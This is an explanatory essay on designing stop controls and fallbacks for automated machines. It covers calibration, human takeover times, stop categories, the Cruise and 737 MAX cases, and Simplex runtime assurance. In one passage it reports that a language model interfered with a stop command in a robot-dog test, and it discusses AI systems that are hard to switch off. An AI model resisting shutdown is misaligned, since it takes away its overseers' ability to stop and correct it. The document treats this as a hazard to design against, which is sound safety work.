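Learned perception makes such errors harder to notice. When one of two vanes fails, its reading differs from the other's, but a network that interprets camera images usually returns an ordinary-looking answer even when the scene is unlike anything in its training.

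The NTSB found that the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the category changed, it discarded her recorded path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. As in Warsaw, the software drew the wrong conclusion from sensors that could detect what mattered.

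Many networks give a confidence score with each answer. A controller could use this score as the *p* in the rule for overruling, but only if the scores are calibrated, meaning answers with a score of 90% are right about 90% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group answers with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

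Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks tended to be overconfident, and that adjusting all their confidence scores by a single factor fixed much of the problem. But that factor comes from a sample of familiar data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data, which is when a controller most needs a reliable score.

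A small error in a network's confidence score can matter a lot when a wrong decision could do serious harm. Suppose we rate the harm of a needless stop by a warehouse robot at 1 and the harm of hitting a person at 1,000. The robot should stop whenever the probability of a person in its path is above about 0.1%. If its network is 99.95% confident that the path is clear, it drives on. But if the path is clear in only 99% of such cases, the average harm from driving on is 10, compared with about 1 for stopping.

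Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the same kind of robot models as Fang and colleagues. They found that models could be both more successful and well calibrated, and that averaging confidence over several rewordings of an instruction improved calibration. Confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress on the task, but an operator would rather have a reliable estimate before the robot moves.

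Another approach is to train a separate detector on signals inside the model. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained one using recordings of successful and failed robot tasks, and it could also predict failures on tasks it had not been trained on. They set its alarm threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Roughly, if only 5% of known successful runs score above the threshold, a new successful run will set off a false alarm about 5% of the time, provided it resembles the earlier ones. When the robot meets a situation unlike those in the earlier runs, the false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed. The method also does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

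Voting between learned models has the same weakness as voting between gas sensors, because several can make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The study didn't test robot models, but two trained on similar data could well share errors too.

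An operator's objection may deserve more weight when it contradicts a learned model than when it contradicts another well-checked sensor, because people and neural networks tend to misjudge different scenes. A person standing beside the robot is a better check than a remote operator who sees only the robot's camera images, because the remote operator can notice a wrong interpretation of those images but not something the camera has missed.

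## Can the person stop the machine in time, and is it safe once stopped?

A protective function that is sometimes wrong does less harm if a person can stop it quickly and the machine is safe once stopped. People who want the operator to make the final decision must assume that both are usually true. Those who would let a machine overrule its operator point to emergencies that leave a person too little time to act.

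### The time budget

An operator can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to reach the control + time for the machine to respond

is less than the time until the harm occurs. Moving a stop button closer might save an operator a second, but that is no use if she needs ten seconds to work out that anything is wrong and the harm is five seconds away.

Boeing in effect assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds, but the Lion Air crew that landed safely needed more than three and a half minutes.

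The time budget has more stages when an organisation has to act. In *SoK*, a review of AI in power grids, water supply and other critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "detection-to-containment latency", the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone confirms that the danger is contained. This includes the time spent checking the alert, escalating it and getting approval. Software that detects a fault within milliseconds can still be too slow by this measure if the staff can't tell from its alert what to do.

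People can sometimes stop a system as a precaution before they understand the problem, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes. Factory emergency stops work this way.

Engineers can also design a machine to stop without the worker having to notice or decide anything. A light curtain is a row of light beams in front of a press, and the press stops when a hand breaks one of them. To decide where to put the curtain, engineers multiply the press's stopping time by the speed of a hand, which the standard ISO 13855 sets at 2 metres per second for short distances. If the press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.4 metres away.

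### How long drivers need to take over

The best measurements of human takeover come from cars that drive themselves part of the time. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives. Researchers signal the volunteer to take over and record how long he or she takes to brake or steer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 such studies. The mean takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

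Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing anything else that needed their eyes. They also took longer if they had not yet practised a takeover in the experiment, or if the signal was only visual, without sound or vibration. They were quicker when the situation was urgent.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over from an automated car on a simulated motorway with no danger ahead. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest takeover took almost 26 seconds. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so they would probably have needed less time in an emergency.

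Suppose a car is driving itself at 30 metres per second and there is a broken-down truck 150 metres ahead. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within 3.1 seconds. A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds will just stop in time, but many slower drivers won't. A designer therefore needs to know how long slow drivers take, which is hard to infer from the average.

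Drivers who take over quickly can still drive badly. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers could need up to about 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Most studies stop measuring long before that.

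The volunteers were also awake and knew they were in an experiment. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months may well be slower.

United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop on its own. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, which is probably further than its sensors can reliably detect. The regulation therefore requires the car to handle sudden dangers itself, and relies on the driver only for problems the car can predict or that can wait.

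### Why a person who rarely acts is least ready

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge explained why a person who rarely has to act will probably act badly when it matters. Skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran a plant well by hand becomes clumsy after years of watching it run itself. But operators mostly have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

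An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge described operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep up their attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening.

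When a computer decides faster than a person can think, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Thapa and colleagues describe the same problem in newer AI systems, which can take irreversible actions before anyone has reviewed them.

Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She suggested that they run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or else practise on a simulator. Airlines use simulators widely, but a simulator prepares pilots only for failures that someone thought to simulate. Boeing never simulated the false reading together with all the alerts it set off.

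Her argument weakens the case for relying on an operator who seldom intervenes. It also weakens the case for letting the machine overrule people, because even when the machine is right to do so, they get less practice and will be less ready when it is wrong.

### The Saylor crash: a button that had to be held

On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving near San Diego with three members of his family when the car accelerated out of control. It was a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him while servicing his own. A passenger phoned the emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck and the brakes weren't working. The car crashed, and all four died.

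The likely cause was a floor mat from a different Lexus model. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, said that according to preliminary police information, the mat may have interfered with the accelerator pedal. The sheriff's investigators also suspected the mat but could not rule out other mechanical or electronic problems (Vartabedian and Bensinger, 2009, *Lexus in CHP officer’s crash had been flagged for sudden acceleration*). Three days before the crash, another customer had told the dealer about sudden acceleration in the same car.

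The car had a button instead of an ignition key. A quick push turned the engine off when the car was in park, but Automotive Fleet reported that in a moving car the driver had to hold the button for three seconds. The Los Angeles Times calculated in *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* that Saylor's car would have travelled 528 feet (161 metres) in that time, a speed of 120 miles per hour. The newspaper also pointed out that a driver might push the button repeatedly, not knowing that it had to be held.

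According to IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, noted that the dashboard did not explain the three-second hold. The owner's manual did, but few people read the manual of a car they have borrowed for a day.

The hold was plausibly meant to stop someone from switching off the engine at speed with an accidental touch and losing the power assistance for the steering. But it also made the control harder to use in an emergency.

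The three seconds alone probably did not decide the outcome, because the emergency call lasted much longer. Nobody knows whether Saylor tried the button. If he did, the delay would have come from not understanding how it worked, because drivers learn from ordinary use that a quick push is enough.

Saylor had other ways to stop the car, but they had problems too. Shifting into neutral would have disconnected the engine from the wheels, but a driver has to think of it. The brakes lose much of their power assistance if a driver pumps them while the throttle is wide open. When NHTSA tested the same model after earlier complaints, stopping it in this condition took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal, compared with 30 normally. Saylor had served 19 years in the highway patrol and trained in high-speed driving, so few drivers would have been better prepared.

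### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | A press, which a spring-loaded brake then holds |
| 1 | It stays on while the machine comes to a halt, then goes off | A heavy spindle that its own motor slows down |
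| 2 | It stays on after the halt | A robot arm that pauses while someone loads a part |

An emergency stop has to be category 0, which cuts the power driving the machine immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a halt and then cuts the power. If the power stayed on, a fault in the controller could set the machine moving again while someone was reaching into it.

Category 0 suits a mechanical press because the press needs power to move but not to stay still. When the power goes off, the clutch releases and the spring applies the brake. The controller plays no part, so the stop works even if the controller has malfunctioned.

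A category 1 stop has less of that independence, because the machine uses its motors, and often its controller, to slow down. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has halted. This is a good safeguard for a spindle, which at worst coasts to a stop.

### Machines that need power to be safe

An aircraft cannot be safely shut down in the air. If a crew could cut all power at cruising altitude, the aircraft could at best glide. Cockpit stop controls therefore disconnect single functions, as the 737's cutout switches do, and the aircraft still has to fly to a runway.

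A car in traffic is a less extreme case. If its power goes off at speed, it coasts while the steering gets heavier and the brakes lose their assistance, and it may end up in a lane where other drivers don't expect it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped to shape, gives driving as an example of why shutdown can be difficult. Another controller has to take over the critical task, and it needs working sensors and brakes of its own.

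A robot that balances on two legs stays upright only by constantly correcting itself. Suppose its joints lock when the power goes, so that it falls like a plank, and treat its weight as concentrated 0.9 metres above the floor. A small lean then grows exponentially, with a time constant of

√(0.9 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.3 seconds,

and so doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A robot that was 2° off vertical when it lost power would be 60° over after about 1.2 seconds. Anyone standing next to it would have to get out of the way in less than half the average takeover time of the drivers in simulators.

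None of the three categories fits such a robot well. Category 0 makes it fall. Category 2 leaves it standing with the power on, so nobody can safely go near it if its software is faulty. Category 1 looks best because the robot can kneel or lie down before the power goes off, but this takes time and depends on the balance software, which may be what someone is trying to stop. The timer that makes a category 1 stop dependable for a spindle would also make the robot fall if it ran out while the robot was still halfway down.

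Manufacturers are choosing category 1 anyway. Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid robot Digit in 2025. In its early warehouse jobs, Digit worked in areas that kept people out while it ran, so a fall would have damaged only the robot and whatever it was carrying. This protection disappears once humanoids work alongside people, and enabling them to do so is much of the reason for giving them a human shape.

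Safety standards for robots that need power to stay upright are still being developed. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but its requirements suit robots that stay upright without power. The International Organization for Standardization is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which includes robots that balance on legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025, and standards often take several years to go from that stage to publication. A study group of the engineering association IEEE also recommended in 2025 that standards bodies develop ways to measure and test the stability of humanoids.

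### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

When a self-driving car cannot carry on, it should reach a state that developers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk may not be minimal.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal. She passed in front of an empty driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and paused in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyze what happened next. Koopman used that analysis, which Cruise released (Cruise, 2024), to reconstruct the timeline.

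| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, having only just begun to brake |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a halt |
| 1.83 | It moves off again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software registers a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
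| 8.8 | The car stops, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

The car's software chose what to do after a collision partly by where the impact was. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects could see little of the woman except a raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. It therefore recorded a side collision, although the collision was frontal. If it had classified the collision correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, it followed the rule for side collisions, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

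Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As with the Airbus at Warsaw, working equipment produced a wrong inference. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

The remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. They connected when it was already pulling over and apparently saw slightly delayed video. Even with a stop button, they would have had only about four seconds to work out that someone was under the car.

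Koopman argues that once the car had hit what might be a person and then lost track of them, it should not have moved without approval from the remote staff. In Baum and Laux's terms, this would have made the remote worker a "gate", without whom the car could not go on. It would also have given the worker more time to decide, because the car would have stayed still in the meantime.

The argument for pulling over is that a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design, but he thinks a short wait is justified anyway. The wait seems right on a city street with a 25 mph limit, but less obviously so on a motorway, where a stationary car is in much more danger.

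Cruise recalled the software. NHTSA (2023) warned in the recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the recall covered 950 driving systems, and the updated software would have kept the car stopped on 2 October. The company estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles, so it was unlikely to find the flaw by waiting for accidents.

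A separate set of fallback stops ended the dragging. Cruise had defined several degrees of malfunction, with simpler manoeuvres for the more serious ones. A car with reduced performance would pull over to a safe location, while one that had completely lost its main driving system would stop in its lane. On 2 October the spinning wheel made the software register a malfunction and abandon the pullover. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

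### When an organisation cannot afford to stop

Sometimes the operators have a working switch and plenty of time, but depend on what the machine provides. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find it hard to use them because it has no workable alternative.

Suppose software runs the pumps and valves of a city's water supply, and the staff suspect that it has become faulty. A faulty system would do 1,000 units of harm if they left it on. Stopping it makes sense if

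probability of a fault × 1,000 > cost of stopping.

If the staff can run the pumps by hand, stopping the software does perhaps 1 unit of harm, so they should stop it as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1%. If the people who knew how to do this have retired and nobody has replaced them, stopping leaves the city without water and might do 300 units of harm, so the staff should wait until the probability exceeds 30%. The switch and the rules about who may use it are the same in both cases, but the company needs far stronger evidence before it acts in the second. Collecting that evidence takes time, during which the software may be doing damage.

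Organisations do sometimes stop an essential service. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for about five days, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran out of fuel. Anyone who has to make a similar decision on weaker evidence will remember those shortages.

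A backup helps only if it doesn't depend on the system being stopped. Thapa and colleagues warn that many infrastructure operators may come to rely on the same AI model, so compromising it could affect them all. Switching that model off would also affect them all, including any whose backup used it. Infrastructure also has to run continuously, which leaves little time for testing, so an operator may not know whether a backup works until it is needed.

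Sienicki and Sienicki list independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over as ways to make stopping less disruptive. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut from a budget.

The dependence can also be commercial. Cruise's business depended on its driverless taxis, although San Francisco could have managed without them. After the collision, Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road, and Koopman reports that its chief executive justified this by calling the accident an "extremely rare event". The company took about three weeks to review whether such an accident could happen again. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless fleet two days later.

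## Design principles for a stop control that stays usable

As far as anyone knows, the cutout switches on the 737 MAX, the engine button in Mark Saylor's car and the power switch outside the laboratory all worked as designed. But the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, the engine button had to be held for three seconds, which the dashboard did not mention, and the power switch was on the wrong side of a locked door. The nine rules below aim to prevent failures like these. They come mostly from accidents and engineering practice, and few experiments have tested them, so each rule needs to be tested on the machine it will be applied to.

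### Run the stop path outside the controller

If a stop command passes through the controller's software, a software fault can block it, or a language model can interfere with it, as in Palisade Research's test with a robot dog. A stop that relies on the controller's sensors or power supply has the same weakness.

The usual remedy is to run current through the stop button to a relay, an electrically operated switch that connects the motors to their power supply. Pressing the button interrupts the current, so the relay opens and the motors lose power. A second wire can send a signal to the controller, but the stop works without the controller. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so most faults in the stop path stop the machine instead of leaving it with a button that doesn't work. The drawback is that a loose connection occasionally stops the machine needlessly.

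A machine that needs power to be safe, such as a robot balancing on two legs, needs a small separate controller for stopping, with its own sensors and battery.

To test whether the stop button works independently of the controller, engineers can crash the controller's software, unplug its sensors and cut its power, pressing the button each time. If the controller is a learned model, they should also replace it with a program written to resist being stopped, because a successful stop may only show that the model cooperated.

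### Make stopping one action in a familiar place

People under stress do what they have practised. But a quick push of the button, which turned off the Lexus's engine when the car was parked, did not turn it off when the car was moving. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop it on the MAX when the new flight control software was commanding it.

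The stop control should be the action people already use to stop the machine moving, or else a standard device such as the red button on a yellow background that factory workers know. It has to be within reach wherever people work. That takes up valuable space, and people will sometimes press it by accident.

Designers are poor test subjects for a stop control because they know where everything is. A better test is to startle people who have never seen the machine and have had no instructions, then time how long they take to stop it. The results should include the slowest times and the wrong controls people tried first, since an average time shows neither.

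### Let the stop win over every other function

A gas reading overrode the technician's "open" button. A remote command, a software update or another active protective function can also override a stop. The simplest way to prevent this is to place the stop last in the chain, just before the motors, so that nothing after it can restore their power.

Testers have to try the stop while the other functions are running, both individually and in combination. A machine with 12 functions has 66 pairs that could be active together, so most of these trials need to be automated.

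A stop control that overrides everything else also lets an operator who misjudges the situation shut off a safety system that is working, as happened at Three Mile Island. Designers can reduce this risk by giving a vital safety system its own stop, separate from the one for the whole machine.

### Make it last until a person decides otherwise

MCAS activated again five seconds after a pilot stopped trimming. A stop button can prevent this kind of restart by locking in the pressed position until someone releases it, with a separate control for starting the machine again. Software that the operator has switched off should also stay off until the operator turns it back on.

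A short test would miss many cases in which a stopped machine starts again. Engineers should leave the machine stopped overnight with the false reading that caused the problem still present. They should then restart its computer, cut and restore its power, and reconnect it to its network. If the machine moves after any of these steps, the control paused it but did not keep it stopped.

### Leave the operator's own controls working

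The switches the Ethiopian Airlines crew used to stop MCAS also cut off their own electric trim. A stop control can avoid this by disconnecting the automatic function where its commands join the operator's, before they reach the shared motor, so the operator can still use the motor.

The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that one of the two cutout switches on the previous generation of the 737 disconnected only the automatic trim, leaving the pilots' electric trim working, while either switch on the MAX disconnected both. But the procedure for a runaway stabilizer required crews to use both switches even on the older aircraft, so the better wiring would have helped only a crew that departed from the procedure.

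Having a separate switch for each function also makes it harder to stop the automation with a single action. Designers can group the switches so that one movement stops all automatic action and leaves every manual control working.

A stop control should be tested from the worst condition the machine can reach before someone stops it. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that meant a pilot trying to wind the stabilizer back by hand when it was far out of position and the aircraft was flying fast.

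### Limit the protective function and make it yield

A protective function that can repeat an action needs a limit on its total effect, which only the operator can reset. Limiting each action is not enough because the effects can add up. One MCAS activation moved the stabilizer 2.5°, so seven in a row with no correction would have moved it through its full range of about 17°.

It should also stop acting when there are signs that its sensors are unreliable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists requirements for Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system. Monitors must check the equipment it relies on for failures, and it must not start a recovery if they detect one. Otherwise a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The requirements also forbid recoveries during landing or aerial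 refuelling. They put doing no harm first, as does the civilian design by LeClair and colleagues, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. Otherwise, the controller receives a guess that it can't distinguish from a reliable answer.

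A function that yields leaves the operator without its protection, perhaps while a broken sensor is also causing other problems, so the function must alert the operator that it has stopped acting. Testers can feed each sensor frozen, drifting and absurd values, and then give two sensors the same wrong value, which a simple comparison of the two will miss.

### Tell the operator what the machine did and why

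MAX pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but the cockpit displayed no message identifying MCAS or the reading that had triggered it. A useful message would have given the action, the reason and how to stop it, such as "Trimming nose down. Left angle of attack 74°. Trim switches interrupt." The crew could then have compared that angle with the reading from the other vane.

Auto GCAS has to notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and record data about each one. If the operator is too busy to read a message, the next crew or the maintenance staff can still use the recorded data.

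Each additional message makes the others easier to miss. The MAX crews already had several alerts at once and might not have noticed one more light. Designers can check whether an operator understands what the machine is doing by freezing a simulator shortly after the machine has acted and asking the operator what it did, why, and what it will do next.

A learned controller's reason for an action may not exist in a form that anyone can read. The machine can still report the instruction it received, its sensor data and its movement. If a language model adds an explanation, the operator should treat it as a guess.

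### Approve an exit for every stage of a task

A machine may be safe to stop at one moment and dangerous to stop at the next. Gill-Lakhowal (*Physical AI Safety*, 2026) points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. The table shows this for an invented robot arm that fetches a bottle of acid and pours some into a tank.

| Stage | If the arm stops dead | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
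| Reaching for the bottle | No harm | Stop at once |
| Carrying the bottle | The bottle hangs over the floor | Set it down at the nearest marked place |
| Pouring | Acid keeps running out | Turn the bottle upright, then set it down |

Some machines need much longer to stop safely. According to the University of York's post, a ship may have to keep working for several days to reach port, or hold its position until a rescue mission arrives. An aeroplane can circle while its crew or remote operator decides what to do.

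Factories may already have documented many ways to stop a process. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they fail, and two standards, PackML and ISA-88, that describe the states of packaging machines and batch processes. Engineers still have to check whether these cover every stage.

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authorization from a fault or a hazard. Suppose a manager cancels the job while the arm is pouring safely. A monitor that looks for danger would find none, so the arm would continue without permission. The cancellation needs its own path to the motors, and someone has to decide beforehand which movements the arm may still make after its permission ends.

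Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing this by withdrawing the robot's authorization at random moments and checking its behavior against the approved exit. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had throughout.

Withdrawing authorization at random times can expose dangerous moments that nobody listed as a separate stage, but it easily misses short ones. If the dangerous part of pouring lasts 2 seconds in a 100-second cycle, there is a 13% chance that 100 random trials all miss it. Testers would need 149 trials to be 95% sure of hitting it at least once. They should also withdraw authorization at every change of stage.

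These exits are harder to define for a robot that does many different jobs. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson say the safety implications of giving AI a body are largely unknown, and warn that a body may make a system much harder to shut off.

### Rehearse stopping

Skills fade, as Bainbridge observed, and stop circuits also fail unnoticed because nobody uses them on an ordinary day. Suppose a stop circuit breaks on average once in ten years. If staff test it once a year, a fault goes undetected for six months on average, so the circuit doesn't work about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

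Rehearsals should test the staff as well as the stop circuit. The staff stop the real machine, bring it to its exit state, run the process by hand for a while and restart the machine. Some rehearsals should be unannounced. The organisation can then compare how long the staff took with how quickly a real failure would do harm.

Each rehearsal of a stop interrupts work and carries some risk, so managers will be tempted to replace it with a form to sign. A company that can't tolerate a planned ten-minute stop probably can't tolerate an emergency one either.

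### How a simple controller can take over from a complex one

Engineers can seldom prove that a complex controller is safe, but they can sometimes prove it for a simple one. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a way to use both together, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw, a doctoral student of Sha's, wrote in 2008 that it combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

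*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove it for a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, remove or change any items, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct and usually ready quickly.

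A computer often can't check whether a movement is the right one. It can check whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards. Runtime assurance, the wider family of methods to which Simplex belongs, uses this check to divide the work among three parts:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the machine's condition after that command.
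3. If the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Consider an invented warehouse cart that can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The simple controller does nothing except brake. At speed *v* and distance *d* from a wall, the cart can still stop if

*v*² ≤ 2 × 2 × *d*.

Suppose the cart is 4.4 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, and the monitor checks a new command every tenth of a second. The complex controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the cart would be moving at 4.2 metres per second with 3.99 metres left. It would need 4.41 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the cart brakes. If the complex controller had proposed to keep the cart's speed constant, the cart would have had exactly the 4 metres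 it needed to stop, and the monitor would have allowed the command.

The monitor needs no information about how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking safety therefore gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check each time they change the controller. This makes the scheme attractive for learned models. Zheng and colleagues propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for machines that use large general-purpose models, but their paper is a research agenda, and much of what they propose still has to be built.

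The Boeing 777 has used a related arrangement for decades. According to Sha, it has sophisticated flight software and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can handle.

### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation for the cart is reliable only if its figures are accurate. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it will hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second even if the monitor works correctly. A wrong distance reading would have a similar effect. Engineers can allow for some error by making the cart brake earlier, but this also makes it slower and more likely to brake needlessly.

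Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the engineers have allowed for. The first requirement is another form of the rule about a separate stop path.

The switching rule is specific to each machine, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes, so engineers can't use a ready-made one. The simple controller may also perform worse than the main one, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). For some machines, nobody has a simple controller that is provably safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) addresses this by allowing a backup controller that may be wrong. In schemes of this kind, the computer checks each plan the backup produces.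 If the latest plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed.

For a balancing robot, the stop button would switch control to the simple controller, which would make the robot kneel or lie down. The monitor would have to keep the robot in positions from which it could still kneel. This seems more promising than cutting the power, but proving that a robot can always kneel safely is much harder than proving that a cart can brake.

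### When the complex controller is a person

Hobbs and colleagues say the complex controller in this scheme may be a human operator instead of a computer, and Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify. His example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more painkiller. The pump has to be safe even if the patient asks for a lethal dose, so it must be able to withhold the drug.

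Most people would want that refusal, but a scheme that protects people from a faulty controller can also overrule a person who is right. Suppose a worker is driving the warehouse cart with a joystick, and the "wall" is a curtain of plastic strips that carts routinely push through. The worker knows this, but the monitor treats the curtain as a solid wall, so the cart brakes every time. MCAS had a similar layout, with the pilots in the place of the complex controller and a single vane supplying the monitor's data.

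A monitor can reject a person's command if the command enters the system before the monitor. A driverless car's monitor might even reject an order to stop, because a stationary car on a motorway is in danger. Connecting the person's controls after the monitor prevents such rejections but removes the monitor's protection. A sensible compromise is to send ordinary commands through the monitor and connect the stop control after it.

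Auto GCAS includes such an exit. The pilot can cancel a recovery and can also switch the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. One pilot thought a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

The scheme also needs a rule for handing control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that the simple controller keeps control permanently in the traditional version, and proposes returning control to a neural network and retraining the network after its mistakes. Other designs hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, or wait for a person to assess the problem. An automatic return makes sense after a brief recovery that nobody ordered, but a stop ordered by a person should also be ended by a person.

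### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling of several data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it had cut cooling energy by about 40%. The staff found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the software could do it. This changed their role from a "gate" to a "switch", in Baum and Laux's terms.

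*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the new system works. Every five minutes, cloud software receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the software discards any action in which it has low confidence. It checks the best remaining action against limits set by the operators and sends it to the data centre, where a local control system checks it again before carrying it out.

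Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence over the AI's. When they do, the cooling system returns smoothly to the rules that ran it before. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches to a neutral state automatically. The design resembles Simplex, with the cloud software as the complex controller and the older rules as the backup, so operators can leave AI control without having to run every fan by hand.

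Google gave up some of the savings for this. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than it could have used. The AI's improvement over past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months.

Cooling is an easy case for a stop control because a decision every five minutes leaves people time to think, and a proven fallback already existed. The account comes from the company that built the system, and it doesn't include how often operators used the stop control or how well it worked. Staff also get less practice running the cooling themselves the longer the AI does it.

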